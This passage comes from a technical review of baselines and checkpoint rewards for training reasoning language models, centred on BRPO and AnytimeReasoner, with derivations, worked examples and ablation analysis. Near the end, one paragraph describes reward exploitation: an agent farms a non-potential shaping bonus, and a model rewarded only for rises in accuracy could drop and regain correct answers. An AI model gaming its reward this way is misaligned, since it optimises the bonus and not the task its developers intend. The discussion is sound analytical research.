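Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing cannot be the main cause because, in their image tests, models lost correct answers more often on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones (24% of solved questions versus 11%). This is a good argument against the early answers being lucky, but it doesn't remove the effect of counting the best of several hundred attempts. A baseline uses a few fixed checkpoints, so the lower figures are the better guide for mathematics. Losses look more common for programming and factual questions, even with sparse checkpoints.

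A rollout can also give a wrong answer at a checkpoint and still be likely to end correctly. At 90 points in the reasoning where the model had a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a one-sentence "correction" that gave a wrong answer. Only 32.2% of the answers forced immediately afterwards were correct, but when they let the model continue, 93.6% of the rollouts ended correctly, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. The insertion hardly changed the prefix value, but a checkpoint there would have given a baseline of about 0.32 for tokens whose expected reward was 0.94.

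### Falling accuracy in long responses

Other evidence seems to contradict the argument more directly. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. It attributes some overlong reasoning to models that fail to recognise a correct answer they already have. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy declines after a certain length as the output becomes repetitive, and that shorter answers are more accurate on average.

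However, such curves often compare different rollouts at different lengths. Rollouts on easy problems tend to end early with a right answer, so those still running at 4,000 tokens are mostly attempts at hard problems. Their accuracy can be low even if no rollout changed from a right answer to a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues separate changes within rollouts from changes in which rollouts remain by following the same rollouts from one checkpoint to the next. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of unfinished rollouts fell by 8.3 points. The rollouts that continued improved by 8.5 points, but the finished ones, which were mostly right, no longer counted, and this lowered accuracy by 16.8 points.

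The estimated change within rollouts was positive in all eleven tested combinations of model, benchmark and settings. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the estimate was 7.9 points, but the interval ran from -4.4 to 21.8, so it is unclear whether very long reasoning still helps this model.

On some tasks, models become less accurate as they generate more reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents several, but these were built for the purpose because accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The assumption that more text helps is therefore reasonable for the mathematics problems on which Qi and colleagues trained, but less safe elsewhere.

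The timing of the first correct answer also matters for a baseline. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) examined the intermediate solutions that models wrote while solving puzzles. On simple puzzles, the models often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately harder puzzles, they explored wrong solutions first and found the right one late.

A model seldom changes its first candidate answer after writing it down. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most later reflection confirms the existing answer, and that the share that corrects a wrong answer is mostly under 2%. The checkpoint reward would therefore predict the final reward poorly before the first candidate appears and come close to it soon afterwards.

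### From a rising reward to a correlation

Suppose that the checkpoint reward $C$ and the final reward $R$ are each 0 or 1, and that for a given prompt the model is right with probability $p$ at the checkpoint and $q$ at the end. If it never loses a correct answer, both rewards are 1 exactly when the early answer is right, which happens with probability $p$. The covariance is therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(C, R) = p - pq = p(1-q).$$

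This is positive unless the early answer is never right or the final answer always is. Now let the model lose a share $\ell$ of its early correct answers. The probability that both answers are right becomes $p(1-\ell)$, and the covariance becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(C, R) = p\,(1 - \ell - q).$$

The correlation is positive as long as the probability that an early correct answer stays correct is higher than the policy's overall success rate. If the policy solves a prompt 60% of the time, the correlation is positive when fewer than 40% of early correct answers later become wrong. A reward that never falls is therefore sufficient for a positive correlation here, but not necessary.

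*Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) proves a related result for models that read their own earlier attempts. If replacing a wrong attempt in the context with a correct one never lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds, the scores of the attempts are positively associated. This holds even if adding attempts to the context lowers the chance of success.

However, when rewards can take values between 0 and 1, a reward that never falls is no longer enough. Suppose that after one opening, the model quickly narrows the problem to two answers but never determines which is right, so the average reward is 0.5 both at the checkpoint and at the end. After another opening, it sets up the equations carefully, earns 0 at the checkpoint and always reaches the right answer, for a final reward of 1. The reward never falls on either path, but the opening with the higher checkpoint reward has the lower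 final reward, so the correlation is -1. Fractional rewards arise in practice when the checkpoint reward is an average over several answers. The inference therefore needs the further assumption that prefixes which are ahead at the checkpoint tend to stay ahead.

### When the raw reward beats the group mean

As the correlation formula showed, a positively correlated reward may still need scaling before it makes a good baseline. With rewards of 0 and 1, the squared advantage $(R - C)^2$ is 1 if the answer changes between correct and wrong and 0 if it doesn't. The mean squared advantage is therefore the probability of a change:

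$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - C)^2\big] = \Pr(R \neq C) = q - p + 2p\ell.$$

The exact group mean, $q$, leaves a mean squared error of $q(1-q)$. The raw earlier reward is a better baseline only if the probability of a change is below this error. If the model never loses a correct answer, this condition simplifies to $p > q^2$.

The next table gives the mean squared advantage after the checkpoint for a prompt with $q = 0.6$. "Shifted" means adding the constant $q - p$ to the earlier reward so that its average equals $q$. "Best linear use" also scales the reward by the best multiplier.

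| Early accuracy | Early correct answers lost | Exact group mean | Raw earlier reward | Shifted | Best linear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | None | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| 0.4 | One quarter | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.225 |

At an early accuracy of 0.1, using the raw reward as the baseline leaves about twice as much variance as using the group mean, even though the model never loses a correct answer. Most of the excess arises because the baseline's average is too low, since it is nearly always 0 while the policy succeeds 60% of the time. Adding a constant removes almost all of the excess. When the model loses a quarter of its early correct answers, a constant helps little because the earlier reward is noisy. The best multiplier for the earlier reward is then 0.25, so a good baseline would give that reward little weight.

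It takes far fewer lost answers to make the raw reward a poor baseline than to eliminate its correlation with the later reward. With $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.6$, the raw reward beats the exact group mean only if the model loses less than 5% of its early correct answers. The 3.6% loss that Zhou and colleagues measured would give a mean squared error of 0.229, barely below the exact group mean's 0.24. A leave-one-out mean over eight rollouts has an error of 0.274, which raises the limit to about 9%. The limit is also higher for later checkpoints. At $p = 0.55$, it is 17% against the exact mean.

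The condition $p > q^2$ is also easier to meet on hard prompts. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, the raw reward does better once early accuracy exceeds 4%. If the policy solves it 90% of the time, early accuracy must exceed 81%, because most early failures on an easy problem turn into successes.

The raw reward falls short as a baseline even when the model never loses a correct answer, the case that should suit the argument best. A rollout that is right at the checkpoint has an advantage of 0 from then on, which is ideal because nothing after that point affects the outcome. But if a rollout is wrong at the checkpoint, its baseline is 0, which is the same as having no baseline. These rollouts account for the entire 0.20 in the first row of the table. One third of them still succeed, so subtracting 1/3 instead of 0 would lower the figure to 0.133. The group mean can supply part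 of this correction, and Budget Relative Policy Optimization combines the group mean with the earlier rewards.

These figures don't account for the size of the gradient. If the rollouts whose answers change also contain the most unlikely tokens, such as those where the model abruptly abandons a line of reasoning, a bad baseline will add more noise than the table indicates.

These probabilities are all for a single prompt, and a correlation measured across many prompts can be misleading. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. For each prompt, let the early and final answers be independent, with the same chance of being right. Across all prompts, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.64, only because both tend to be higher on easy prompts. Subtracting the group mean already accounts for difficulty and leaves a variance of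 0.09, whereas subtracting the raw earlier reward leaves 0.18.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured success rates along solutions to AIME problems by sampling 100 answers about every 1,000 tokens. The rate generally rose on solutions that ended correctly, with occasional reversals, and stayed low and erratic on those that failed. This is encouraging for checkpoint rewards, but this comparison also mixes easy and hard problems, so it doesn't show how well an early reward separates two rollouts for the same problem.

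The consequences of wrongly assuming that rewards never fall depend on how a method uses that assumption. Nguyen and colleagues point out that TALE, which looks for the smallest number of tokens a model needs for a problem, relies on it to justify a binary search. If a correct answer can disappear and return, that search can settle on the wrong token budget. By contrast, a poor checkpoint reward is still admissible as a baseline for the tokens after it, so it only makes the gradient noisier.

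## Budget Relative Policy Optimization step by step

Budget Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO) is the baseline that Qi and colleagues built on this argument. It mixes the rewards from earlier checkpoints with the group mean, because neither alone predicts the return well over a whole response. BRPO is part of AnytimeReasoner, a training framework they presented at NeurIPS 2025. The framework also changes which rewards count and how the model learns to answer, so its results don't measure the effect of the baseline alone.

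### A reward at every budget

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning and then gives a short answer. Usually, reasoning that reaches the length limit without an answer counts as a failure. AnytimeReasoner instead fixes several token budgets in advance, cuts the finished reasoning at each one and makes the model answer from the part before the cut. In the main experiments, the budgets were 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the reward at each budget was the share of four sampled answers that were correct. If the reasoning ends after 3,000 tokens, the last three budgets all use the complete reasoning.

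Let $C_j$ be the reward at checkpoint $j$, and $P_j$ the weight of that checkpoint, with the $m$ weights summing to one. Training maximises the expected weighted sum

$$J_{\text{anytime}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{m} P_j\, C_j\Big].$$

Qi and colleagues tried three sets of weights. "Base" puts all the weight on the last checkpoint, which is the ordinary objective. "Uniform" weights all checkpoints equally, and "linear" makes each weight proportional to its budget, giving 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Under uniform weights, a rollout that reaches the right answer before token 2,000 and keeps it gets a reward of 1, while one that reaches it after token 6,000 gets 0.25. This favours short reasoning without an explicit length penalty. The practical motive is that a busy online service could interrupt the model early and still get a reasonable answer.

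For an ideal answerer and rewards that are never negative, Qi and colleagues prove that the ordinary objective $J$ lies between two multiples of the new one:

$$J_{\text{anytime}} \le J \le \frac{1}{P_m} J_{\text{anytime}}.$$

They therefore expect better performance across budgets to improve final performance too, but the guarantee is weak. With four equal weights, the upper limit on final performance is four times the lower one, so an anytime score of 0.46 is compatible with any final score from 0.46 to 1. A policy could raise its early accuracy, lose some final accuracy and still score better on the objective, so experiments are needed to check whether this happens.

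### The estimator

Let $k$ be the index of the next checkpoint at or after token $t$. The return-to-go is

$$G_t = \sum_{j \ge k} P_j\, C_j.$$

The baseline has two components, which Qi and colleagues call $V_1$ and $V_2$. (These are only names. They have nothing to do with the prefix values at tokens 1 and 2.) The first component comes from the rollout's own past:

$$V_1 = \frac{\sum_{j<k} \lambda^{k-j}\, C_j}{\sum_{j<k} \lambda^{k-j}} \;\sum_{j \ge k} P_j.$$

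The fraction is a weighted average of the earlier checkpoint rewards. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each checkpoint counts half as much as the one after it. The second factor scales this average to the return. For example, if half of the total weight is still ahead, an average reward of 1 predicts a return of 0.5. $V_1$ is therefore the return the rollout would earn if its reward stayed at its recent average.

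The second component is the group mean of the returns from the same position onward:

$$V_2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} G_t^{(i)}.$$

Rollouts that ended earlier still count in this mean, because their complete reasoning has a score at every later checkpoint. BRPO thus avoids a weakness of the Optimal Token Baseline, which averages over only one rollout once the others have ended.

The baseline moves from $V_2$ to $V_1$ in equal steps along the text:

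$$b_t = \frac{k-1}{m}\,V_1 + \frac{m-k+1}{m}\,V_2.$$

| Token position | Checkpoints in the return | Share of $V_1$ | Share of $V_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | All four | 0 | 1 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | Last three | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4,001 to 6,000 | Last two | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 6,001 to 8,000 | Last one | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The first interval has no earlier reward, so BRPO uses only the group mean there, and the new component doesn't help responses that end within 2,000 tokens. Every quantity in the formula is constant within an interval, so all 2,000 tokens between two checkpoints get the same advantage, regardless of which tokens contained the decisive step. The latest reward in $V_1$ is also up to 2,000 tokens old by the next checkpoint.

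The shares depend only on position and are not fitted to data, unlike the weights of some methods in the section on other ways to estimate what a prefix is worth.

### One token at position 5,000

Take the token at position 5,000, with uniform weights, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a group mean $V_2$ of 0.3. The next checkpoint is the one at 6,000, so $k = 3$. Suppose the four checkpoint rewards are 0, 0.25, 1 and 1, which means that the model found the answer somewhere around this token. The return is $0.25 \times (1 + 1) = 0.5$. The two earlier rewards have weights $\lambda^2 = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so

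$$V_1 = \frac{0.25 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.25}{0.75} \times 0.5 = 0.083.$$

The baseline weights the two components equally, giving $0.5 \times 0.083 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.192$. The advantage is $0.5 - 0.192 = 0.308$.

If the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1, the return is still 0.5, but the model already had the answer at token 4,000. $V_1$ rises to 0.333, so the advantage falls to 0.183. With the group mean alone as the baseline, both rollouts would have an advantage of 0.2. The table also includes two failed rollouts.

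| Checkpoint rewards | Return | $V_1$ | BRPO advantage | Group-mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.308 | 0.2 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.183 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | -0.150 | -0.3 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.333 | -0.317 | -0.3 |

BRPO halves the penalty on a rollout that was already failing and slightly increases it on one that had reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one. Both changes make sense because the tokens around position 5,000 did more harm in the second rollout.

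The second row also shows how far BRPO's baseline is from an exact prefix value. If the model never loses a correct answer, the return from token 4,001 onward is certainly 0.5, so the advantage should be zero. BRPO instead gives 0.183, of which 0.1 comes from the group mean's share of the baseline and 0.083 from averaging in the old reward of 0 at token 2,000. Using only the latest checkpoint would remove the 0.083 but make $V_1$ depend on fewer sampled answers.

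### What the mixture repairs

An earlier reward alone is too low a baseline for rollouts that have not succeeded yet, and mixing in the group mean partly corrects this. The table uses the previous section's example, a prompt that the policy solves 60% of the time, with one earlier checkpoint and only the final reward counting. It shows the mean squared advantage after the checkpoint as the earlier reward's share of the baseline grows. An exact group mean makes up the rest of the baseline.

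| Early accuracy | Early correct answers lost | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 0.24 | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.158 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | None | 0.24 | 0.241 | 0.285 | 0.371 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | One quarter | 0.24 | 0.228 | 0.250 | 0.308 | 0.40 |

In the first row, an even mixture leaves 0.150, close to the 0.133 left by the best linear use of the earlier reward. A 25% share does almost no harm in any row. This supports giving the first checkpoint a small share, as BRPO does.

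Giving earlier rewards a larger share of the baseline is riskier. In the last interval, they supply 75% of the baseline for every prompt, including hard ones where the model rarely has an answer before token 6,000. The second row better represents these hard prompts, for which BRPO would be noisier than the group mean. Setting the shares by position alone assumes that checkpoints become informative at about the same point for all prompts.

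The advantage also has a systematic positive offset, because accuracy usually rises with more reasoning and $V_1$ is therefore on average below the return it predicts. In the first row with equal shares, the offset is 0.1. A positive offset encourages the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues described. Adding the group's average rise in reward to $V_1$ would remove the offset, but BRPO does not do this.

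### Whether the baseline is admissible

$V_1$ passes the test because it uses only checkpoints before token $t$, but $V_2$ fails because the group mean includes the rollout's own return, which token $t$ can affect.

In GRPO, as Han and Hu showed, the same flaw only multiplies the whole gradient by $(G-1)/G$. In BRPO, the factor is not constant, because the share of $V_2$ changes along the text. Write $w = (m-k+1)/m$ for that share and separate out the rollout's own return:

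$$G_t^{(i)} - b_t = \Big(1 - \frac{w}{G}\Big) G_t^{(i)} - \Big[\frac{w}{G}\sum_{l \ne i} G_t^{(l)} + (1-w)\,V_1\Big].$$

Every term in the square bracket is admissible, so the bracket contributes nothing to the expected gradient. The expected gradient for that token is therefore the true gradient multiplied by $1 - w/G$. With 8 rollouts and 4 budgets, this factor is 7/8, 29/32, 15/16 and 31/32 in the four intervals.

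Tokens in the last interval therefore count about 11% more than tokens in the first, relative to the true gradient. This slightly changes the direction of the update, which adjusting the learning rate cannot correct. The effect is small with 8 rollouts but would be larger with fewer. With 2 rollouts, the factors would range from 1/2 to 7/8. Replacing $V_2$ with a leave-one-out mean removes the problem without extra computation.

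Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a closely related effect in *Dr. Kernel*. They trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors over several turns, with a reward after each turn, and subtracted the group's mean return at that turn. Some rollouts end early or run out of context, so the number of valid rollouts $N_t$ varies by turn, and the expected gradient shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/N_t$. If 8 rollouts reach the first turn and 2 reach the last, the factors are 7/8 and 1/2. This gives late turns less weight, whereas BRPO gives them more. Liu and colleagues switched to a leave-one-out mean within each turn, which would also work for BRPO.

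### How the model learns to answer

The checkpoint rewards depend on how well the model can answer from unfinished reasoning. AnytimeReasoner trains this ability separately. At each checkpoint, it gives each of the four sampled answers an advantage equal to its reward minus the average reward of the four. This average is a prefix-based baseline because all four answers continue the same text.

Answer training weights all budgets equally, even when the reasoning is trained only on the final reward. Qi and colleagues call this decoupled optimisation and acknowledge that a strict derivation would use the same weights for both. In the base version, those weights would be zero at the early checkpoints, so the model would get no practice at answering early, although the baseline depends on those answers. With decoupling, one network receives the sum of two gradients from different objectives, so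 the combined update is not the gradient of either objective.

### Keeping the extra answers cheap

With 8 rollouts per problem, 4 checkpoints per rollout and 4 answers per checkpoint, each problem requires 128 answers. At a limit of 128 tokens per answer, the 16 answers for one rollout add at most 2,048 tokens to 8,000 tokens of reasoning. This is practical only if the program does not process the reasoning again for every answer.

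The model generates the full reasoning once, and the program then splits it at the budgets. The inference software vLLM uses prefix caching to reuse its key-value cache, so an answer that branches off at token 6,000 can start from the stored results for the first 6,000 tokens.

Ordinary training code would turn each answer into a separate sequence with its own copy of the reasoning before it. For a full-length rollout, the 16 copies would total 80,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues store the reasoning once and append all the answers at the end, for a total of about 10,000 tokens. A tree-shaped attention mask controls which earlier tokens each token can attend to. A token in an answer from the 4,000-token checkpoint can attend to the question, the first 4,000 tokens of reasoning and the earlier part of its own answer, but not to later reasoning or other answers.

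A full mask for 10,000 tokens would have 100 million entries and could exhaust memory. The program therefore records only the position where each answer branches off, and the FlexAttention library converts these positions into a mask made of blocks. The training loss excludes the text that the program inserted to end the reasoning and ask for the answer.

With these measures, a run took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors, and the total overhead compared with GRPO stayed below 10%.

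### Measured correlation and variance

Before training, Qi and colleagues measured how well the two components predict the return. They used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with eight equally weighted checkpoints 1,000 tokens apart and $\lambda = 0.5$. $V_1$ correlated weakly with the return early in the reasoning and more strongly later, while the correlation for $V_2$ weakened as the reasoning went on. BRPO's baseline left much less normalised variance than GRPO's, especially late in long reasoning.

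At a given position, $V_2$ is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so it can correlate with the return only across prompts. The measured correlations must therefore pool prompts of different difficulty, and part of $V_1$'s correlation probably reflects difficulty too, which the group mean already captures. The variance comparison is more convincing than the correlations, because GRPO's baseline also adjusts for difficulty and still left more noise.

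Qi and colleagues attribute the decline of $V_2$ to the growing difference between the prefixes in a group. That explains why $V_2$ fails to improve, but not why it gets worse. If only the final reward counted, neither the return nor the group mean would change with position, so their correlation over a fixed set of rollouts would stay constant. A more likely cause is that, with equal weights, later returns average over fewer checkpoints and are therefore noisier. The measured advantage over GRPO may therefore differ when only the final reward counts.

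### Results of the full system

The main experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for one pass over 40,315 mathematics problems, with 64 problems per update. It used PPO's clipped updates and, as in Dr. GRPO, did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. The comparison run used GRPO, also without this division. The table shows accuracy after 600 updates. The average covers five mathematics benchmarks at the full budget of 8,000 tokens, and the last column averages accuracy over 32 budgets, one every 250 tokens.

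| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2022 | Five-benchmark average | Average over budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 56.4 | 45.6 | 39.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 65.0 | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| AnytimeReasoner, base | 32.7 | 68.4 | 52.7 | 44.9 |
| AnytimeReasoner, linear | 32.1 | 68.6 | 52.6 | 45.6 |
| AnytimeReasoner, uniform | 32.2 | 68.5 | 52.5 | 46.0 |

The base version beat GRPO by 2.0 points on average, while GRPO beat the untrained model by 5.1. Most of the 2.0-point gain came from the two competition benchmarks, AIME (3.8 points) and AMC (3.4). On the other three, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, the gain was between 0.7 and 1.4 points.

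Rewarding early answers raised the average accuracy over budgets from 44.9 to 46.0 with uniform weights, but made almost no difference to final accuracy. The anytime objective therefore sacrificed little final performance here, and added little to what the other changes achieved.

Qi and colleagues report one figure per method, without a spread across random seeds. They sampled 320 rollouts for each AIME and AMC problem, so the evaluation is precise for these problems, but two training runs with identical settings can end at different accuracies. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a sense of scale in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, which reports 1,668 runs on small models. One of their methods, which chooses training problems of medium difficulty, gained 1.7 points on average over 54 pairs of runs but was ahead in only 42 of them. On the same model, doubling GRPO's learning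 rate gained 1.9 points.

Singh and colleagues also tested a baseline related in purpose to BRPO, a small critic that predicts prefix values from the policy's internal activations. Over 24 seeds, it finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO when both had generated the same number of tokens. Fitting the critic added 23% to 24% to the training time, and with equal training time it finished 0.7 points behind. BRPO, which they did not test, has much lower overhead. Its responses are also more than ten times as long as the 380-token limit in that comparison, which leaves more noise for a prefix-based baseline to remove. Still, their results are a reason to run several seeds before treating a two-point gain as established.

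### What the ablations isolate

AnytimeReasoner differs from GRPO in several ways, and Qi and colleagues ran ablations to separate their effects. The training scripts they released give the exact settings.

| Run | Rewards that count | Baseline | Answers per checkpoint | Answer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Final | Group mean | 1 | As in GRPO |
| GRPO with checkpoint rewards | All four, linear weights | Group mean | 1 | As in GRPO |
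| GRPO with decoupled answers | Final | Group mean | 4 | At all four budgets |
| GRPO with the new baseline | Final | BRPO | 1 | As in GRPO |
| AnytimeReasoner, base | Final | BRPO | 4 | At all four budgets |

The fourth run tests the prefix-based baseline directly. It has the same objective and answer training as GRPO and, apart from the small tilt derived above, the same expected gradient. The early answers affect only the baseline. Qi and colleagues report that this change improved performance on AIME. They do not report an improvement on AMC, the other benchmark they tracked during training, and they present the result as training curves without a final number. This is evidence that an earlier reward can help as a baseline, but it comes from one small benchmark.

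The test conditions also put BRPO at a disadvantage. With one answer per checkpoint, each earlier reward was 0 or 1, which made $V_1$ noisy. The model also had no training in answering from cut-off reasoning, so its early answers were probably worse than that reasoning could have supported. Qi and colleagues suggest that this second problem made the baseline less effective, and performance improved further when they added decoupled answer training.

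That addition teaches the model to answer early, which improves $V_1$, but it also improves the answers that determine the final score. It also averages four answers in the return, which makes the return less noisy regardless of the baseline. If some reasoning leads to a right answer 80% of the time, a single answer has a variance of 0.16 and the average of four has a variance of 0.04. Decoupled answers clearly helped GRPO even with the group mean as the baseline, especially on AMC.

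Comparing the third and fifth runs would be most informative, because their settings differ only in the baseline. The published accuracy tables include the fifth run and plain GRPO but omit the third run. The 2.0-point gain therefore combines the effects of the baseline and the answer training, and the share due to BRPO is unknown.

The second run isolates the checkpoint rewards. Compared with GRPO, they raised both final accuracy and the average over budgets, and shortened the reasoning. GRPO with an explicit length penalty also shortened the reasoning, but it lost accuracy and trained unstably. Qi and colleagues attribute the gains from checkpoint rewards to better credit assignment along the text. But the full system's final accuracy was no higher with checkpoint rewards than without them, perhaps because the other changes had already removed the noise that checkpoint rewards reduce.

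### Larger runs and later use

Qi and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for two passes over the same problems, with 128 problems per update. They raised PPO's upper clipping limit to keep the policy from becoming too deterministic. AnytimeReasoner's accuracy, averaged over budgets, was up to about 5 points higher than GRPO's. Its final accuracy was also higher for most of the training but fluctuated strongly, so the evidence for a better final model is weaker at this size. A further run gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model up to 16,000 tokens and eight equally weighted budgets, and AnytimeReasoner stayed ahead of GRPO on both measures. Neither run tested the baseline separately.

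Independent tests are scarce. Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, reran AnytimeReasoner as a comparison for their own method, using general-purpose Qwen2.5 models and the MATH benchmark. At 1,024 tokens, it beat GRPO at all three model sizes, scoring 42.1% against 38.4% at 1.5 billion parameters, 58.2% against 53.6% at 7 billion and 66.5% against 62.1% at 14 billion. At 4,096 tokens, its lead with the 7-billion-parameter model shrank to 1.4 points.

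These figures are weak support for BRPO. Rahman and colleagues describe BRPO's baseline as the group mean within each budget and criticise it for ignoring how rewards at different budgets are related, but $V_1$ uses that relation. If they trained with the baseline they describe, their comparison tested the anytime objective without the prefix-based part of BRPO. Their paper also contains errors that reduce confidence in its numbers, such as the claim that their own method's 61.5% surpasses GRPO's 62.4%.

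## Subtracting an earlier reward compared with rewarding progress

BRPO uses earlier checkpoint rewards as a baseline. Other methods use the same measurements to reward progress, the increase in the model's chance of answering correctly from one checkpoint to the next. The two approaches can give a token the same multiplier. They differ when a method rewards each stretch of text only for its own progress and not for what it makes possible later.

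### Later gains add up to a difference of two rewards

Let $C_0, C_1, \dots, C_m$ be the checkpoint rewards along one rollout, where $C_0$ comes from an answer without any reasoning and $C_m = R$ is the final reward. Call the text between two checkpoints a segment, and $D_j = C_j - C_{j-1}$ the gain of segment $j$. For a token in segment $k$, the gains from its own segment onward add up to

$$\sum_{j=k}^{m} D_j = (C_k - C_{k-1}) + (C_{k+1} - C_k) + \dots + (C_m - C_{m-1}) = R - C_{k-1}.$$

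The gains from a token's segment onward form a telescoping sum, in which each reward between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Crediting the token with all of these gains is therefore the same as crediting it with the final reward minus the latest reward before its segment.

Suppose the checkpoint rewards are 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. A token in the second segment comes after the reward of 0.5, so the baseline version gives it $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The later changes in reward are -0.25, +0.5 and +0.25, which also add up to 0.5. The two methods agree only if the drop is counted, because rewarding only the increases would give this token 0.75.

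Since $C_{k-1}$ is admissible for tokens in segment $k$, progress rewards summed in this way can reduce noise in the gradient estimate but leave the expected gradient unchanged. If every response to a prompt fails, the expected gradient is still zero, no matter how much progress some of them made.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a task to make it easier to learn. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the extra rewards and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ add

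$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The optimal policies stay the same whatever the potential is. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward for transitions may lead to a suboptimal policy, apart from a positive linear rescaling of the original reward.

With $\gamma = 1$ and the checkpoint reward as the potential, $F$ is the gain of a segment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the theorem through the telescoping sum. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. For policy gradients, the baseline argument gives the stronger result that the expected update is unchanged for every policy, not only that the optimal policy is unchanged.

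*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when episodes have a finite length, the potential of every final state must be zero. The shaping rewards from segment $k$ onward then add up to $-C_{k-1}$, and adding the final reward gives $R - C_{k-1}$, as before. If the final potential is a nonzero value $\Phi_m$, the total is $R + \Phi_m - C_{k-1}$, and the policy learns to maximise $R + \Phi_m$. This is harmless if $\Phi_m$ equals $R$, since it only doubles the objective, but it matters if $\Phi_m$ measures something else.

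*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task in which an agent can exploit a bonus that is not a difference of potentials. The agent can move back and forth between two neighbouring cells and collect a discounted bonus of about 2.0, which is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal. A language model rewarded for rises in accuracy but not penalized for falls would have a similar incentive to abandon correct answers and find them again.

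### When several checkpoints count

The identity extends to an objective that weights all the checkpoints, as in AnytimeReasoner. With the same checkpoint weights $P_j$, let $W_k = \sum_{j \ge k} P_j$ be the total weight still ahead in segment $k$. Subtracting the latest reward, scaled by this weight, from the return-to-go gives

$$\sum_{j \ge k} P_j C_j - W_k C_{k-1} = \sum_{j \ge k} P_j \sum_{i=k}^{j} D_i = \sum_{i \ge k} W_i D_i.$$

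The last step collects the terms that contain the same gain. A gain in segment $i$ raises the reward at checkpoint $i$ and, unless the model loses it again, at every later checkpoint, so its weight is the sum of the weights of those checkpoints. In the example above with four equal weights, the return-to-go in the second segment is 0.5 and the baseline is $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$, which leaves 0.125. The weighted sum of the gains is also $0.75 \times (-0.25) + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.125$.

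This is again potential-based shaping, with the potential $W_{k+1}C_k$ at checkpoint $k$. No weight remains after the last checkpoint, so the final potential is zero. BRPO's own-history component has the same form, except that it averages over all earlier checkpoints. When rewards have been rising, that average is below the latest reward, so tokens also receive some credit for gains that came before them, which adds noise but no bias.

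### When each segment receives only its own gain

The equivalence no longer holds if a method leaves out the later gains. Suppose a model would answer correctly 30% of the time if stopped now, and it can take one of two steps. Step A sets up the equations for a full solution. It leaves accuracy at 30% at first but leads to 80% by the end. Step B narrows the problem to two plausible answers, which raises accuracy to 50% immediately, and accuracy stays there.

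| What the step is paid | Step A | Step B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
| Final reward minus earlier reward | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| Its own gain plus all later gains | 0 + 0.5 | 0.2 + 0 | A |
| Its own gain only | 0 | 0.2 | B |

If the policy chooses each step half of the time and one logit controls the choice, the true gradient towards A is $0.25 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.075$. If each step is rewarded only for its own gain, the gradient is $0.25 \times (0 - 0.2) = -0.05$. Training would then move the policy towards B and lower its final accuracy from 0.65 to 0.5. More rollouts or a better baseline would not correct the direction of the expected update. Partial credit for later gains can correct it. If later gains count with a factor $g$, the reward for A is $0.5g$, which exceeds B's reward of 0.2 when $g$ is above 0.4.

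The short horizon is a problem here because the potential measures how well the model would answer if it had to answer now. If the potential were the exact prefix value, each segment's own gain would be its true advantage. The prefix value is 0.65 before the choice between steps A and B. Step A raises it by 0.15 and step B lowers it by 0.15, so their own gains rank them correctly. Zhang argues more generally that different horizons and continuation policies define different quantities, which should not all be called credit.

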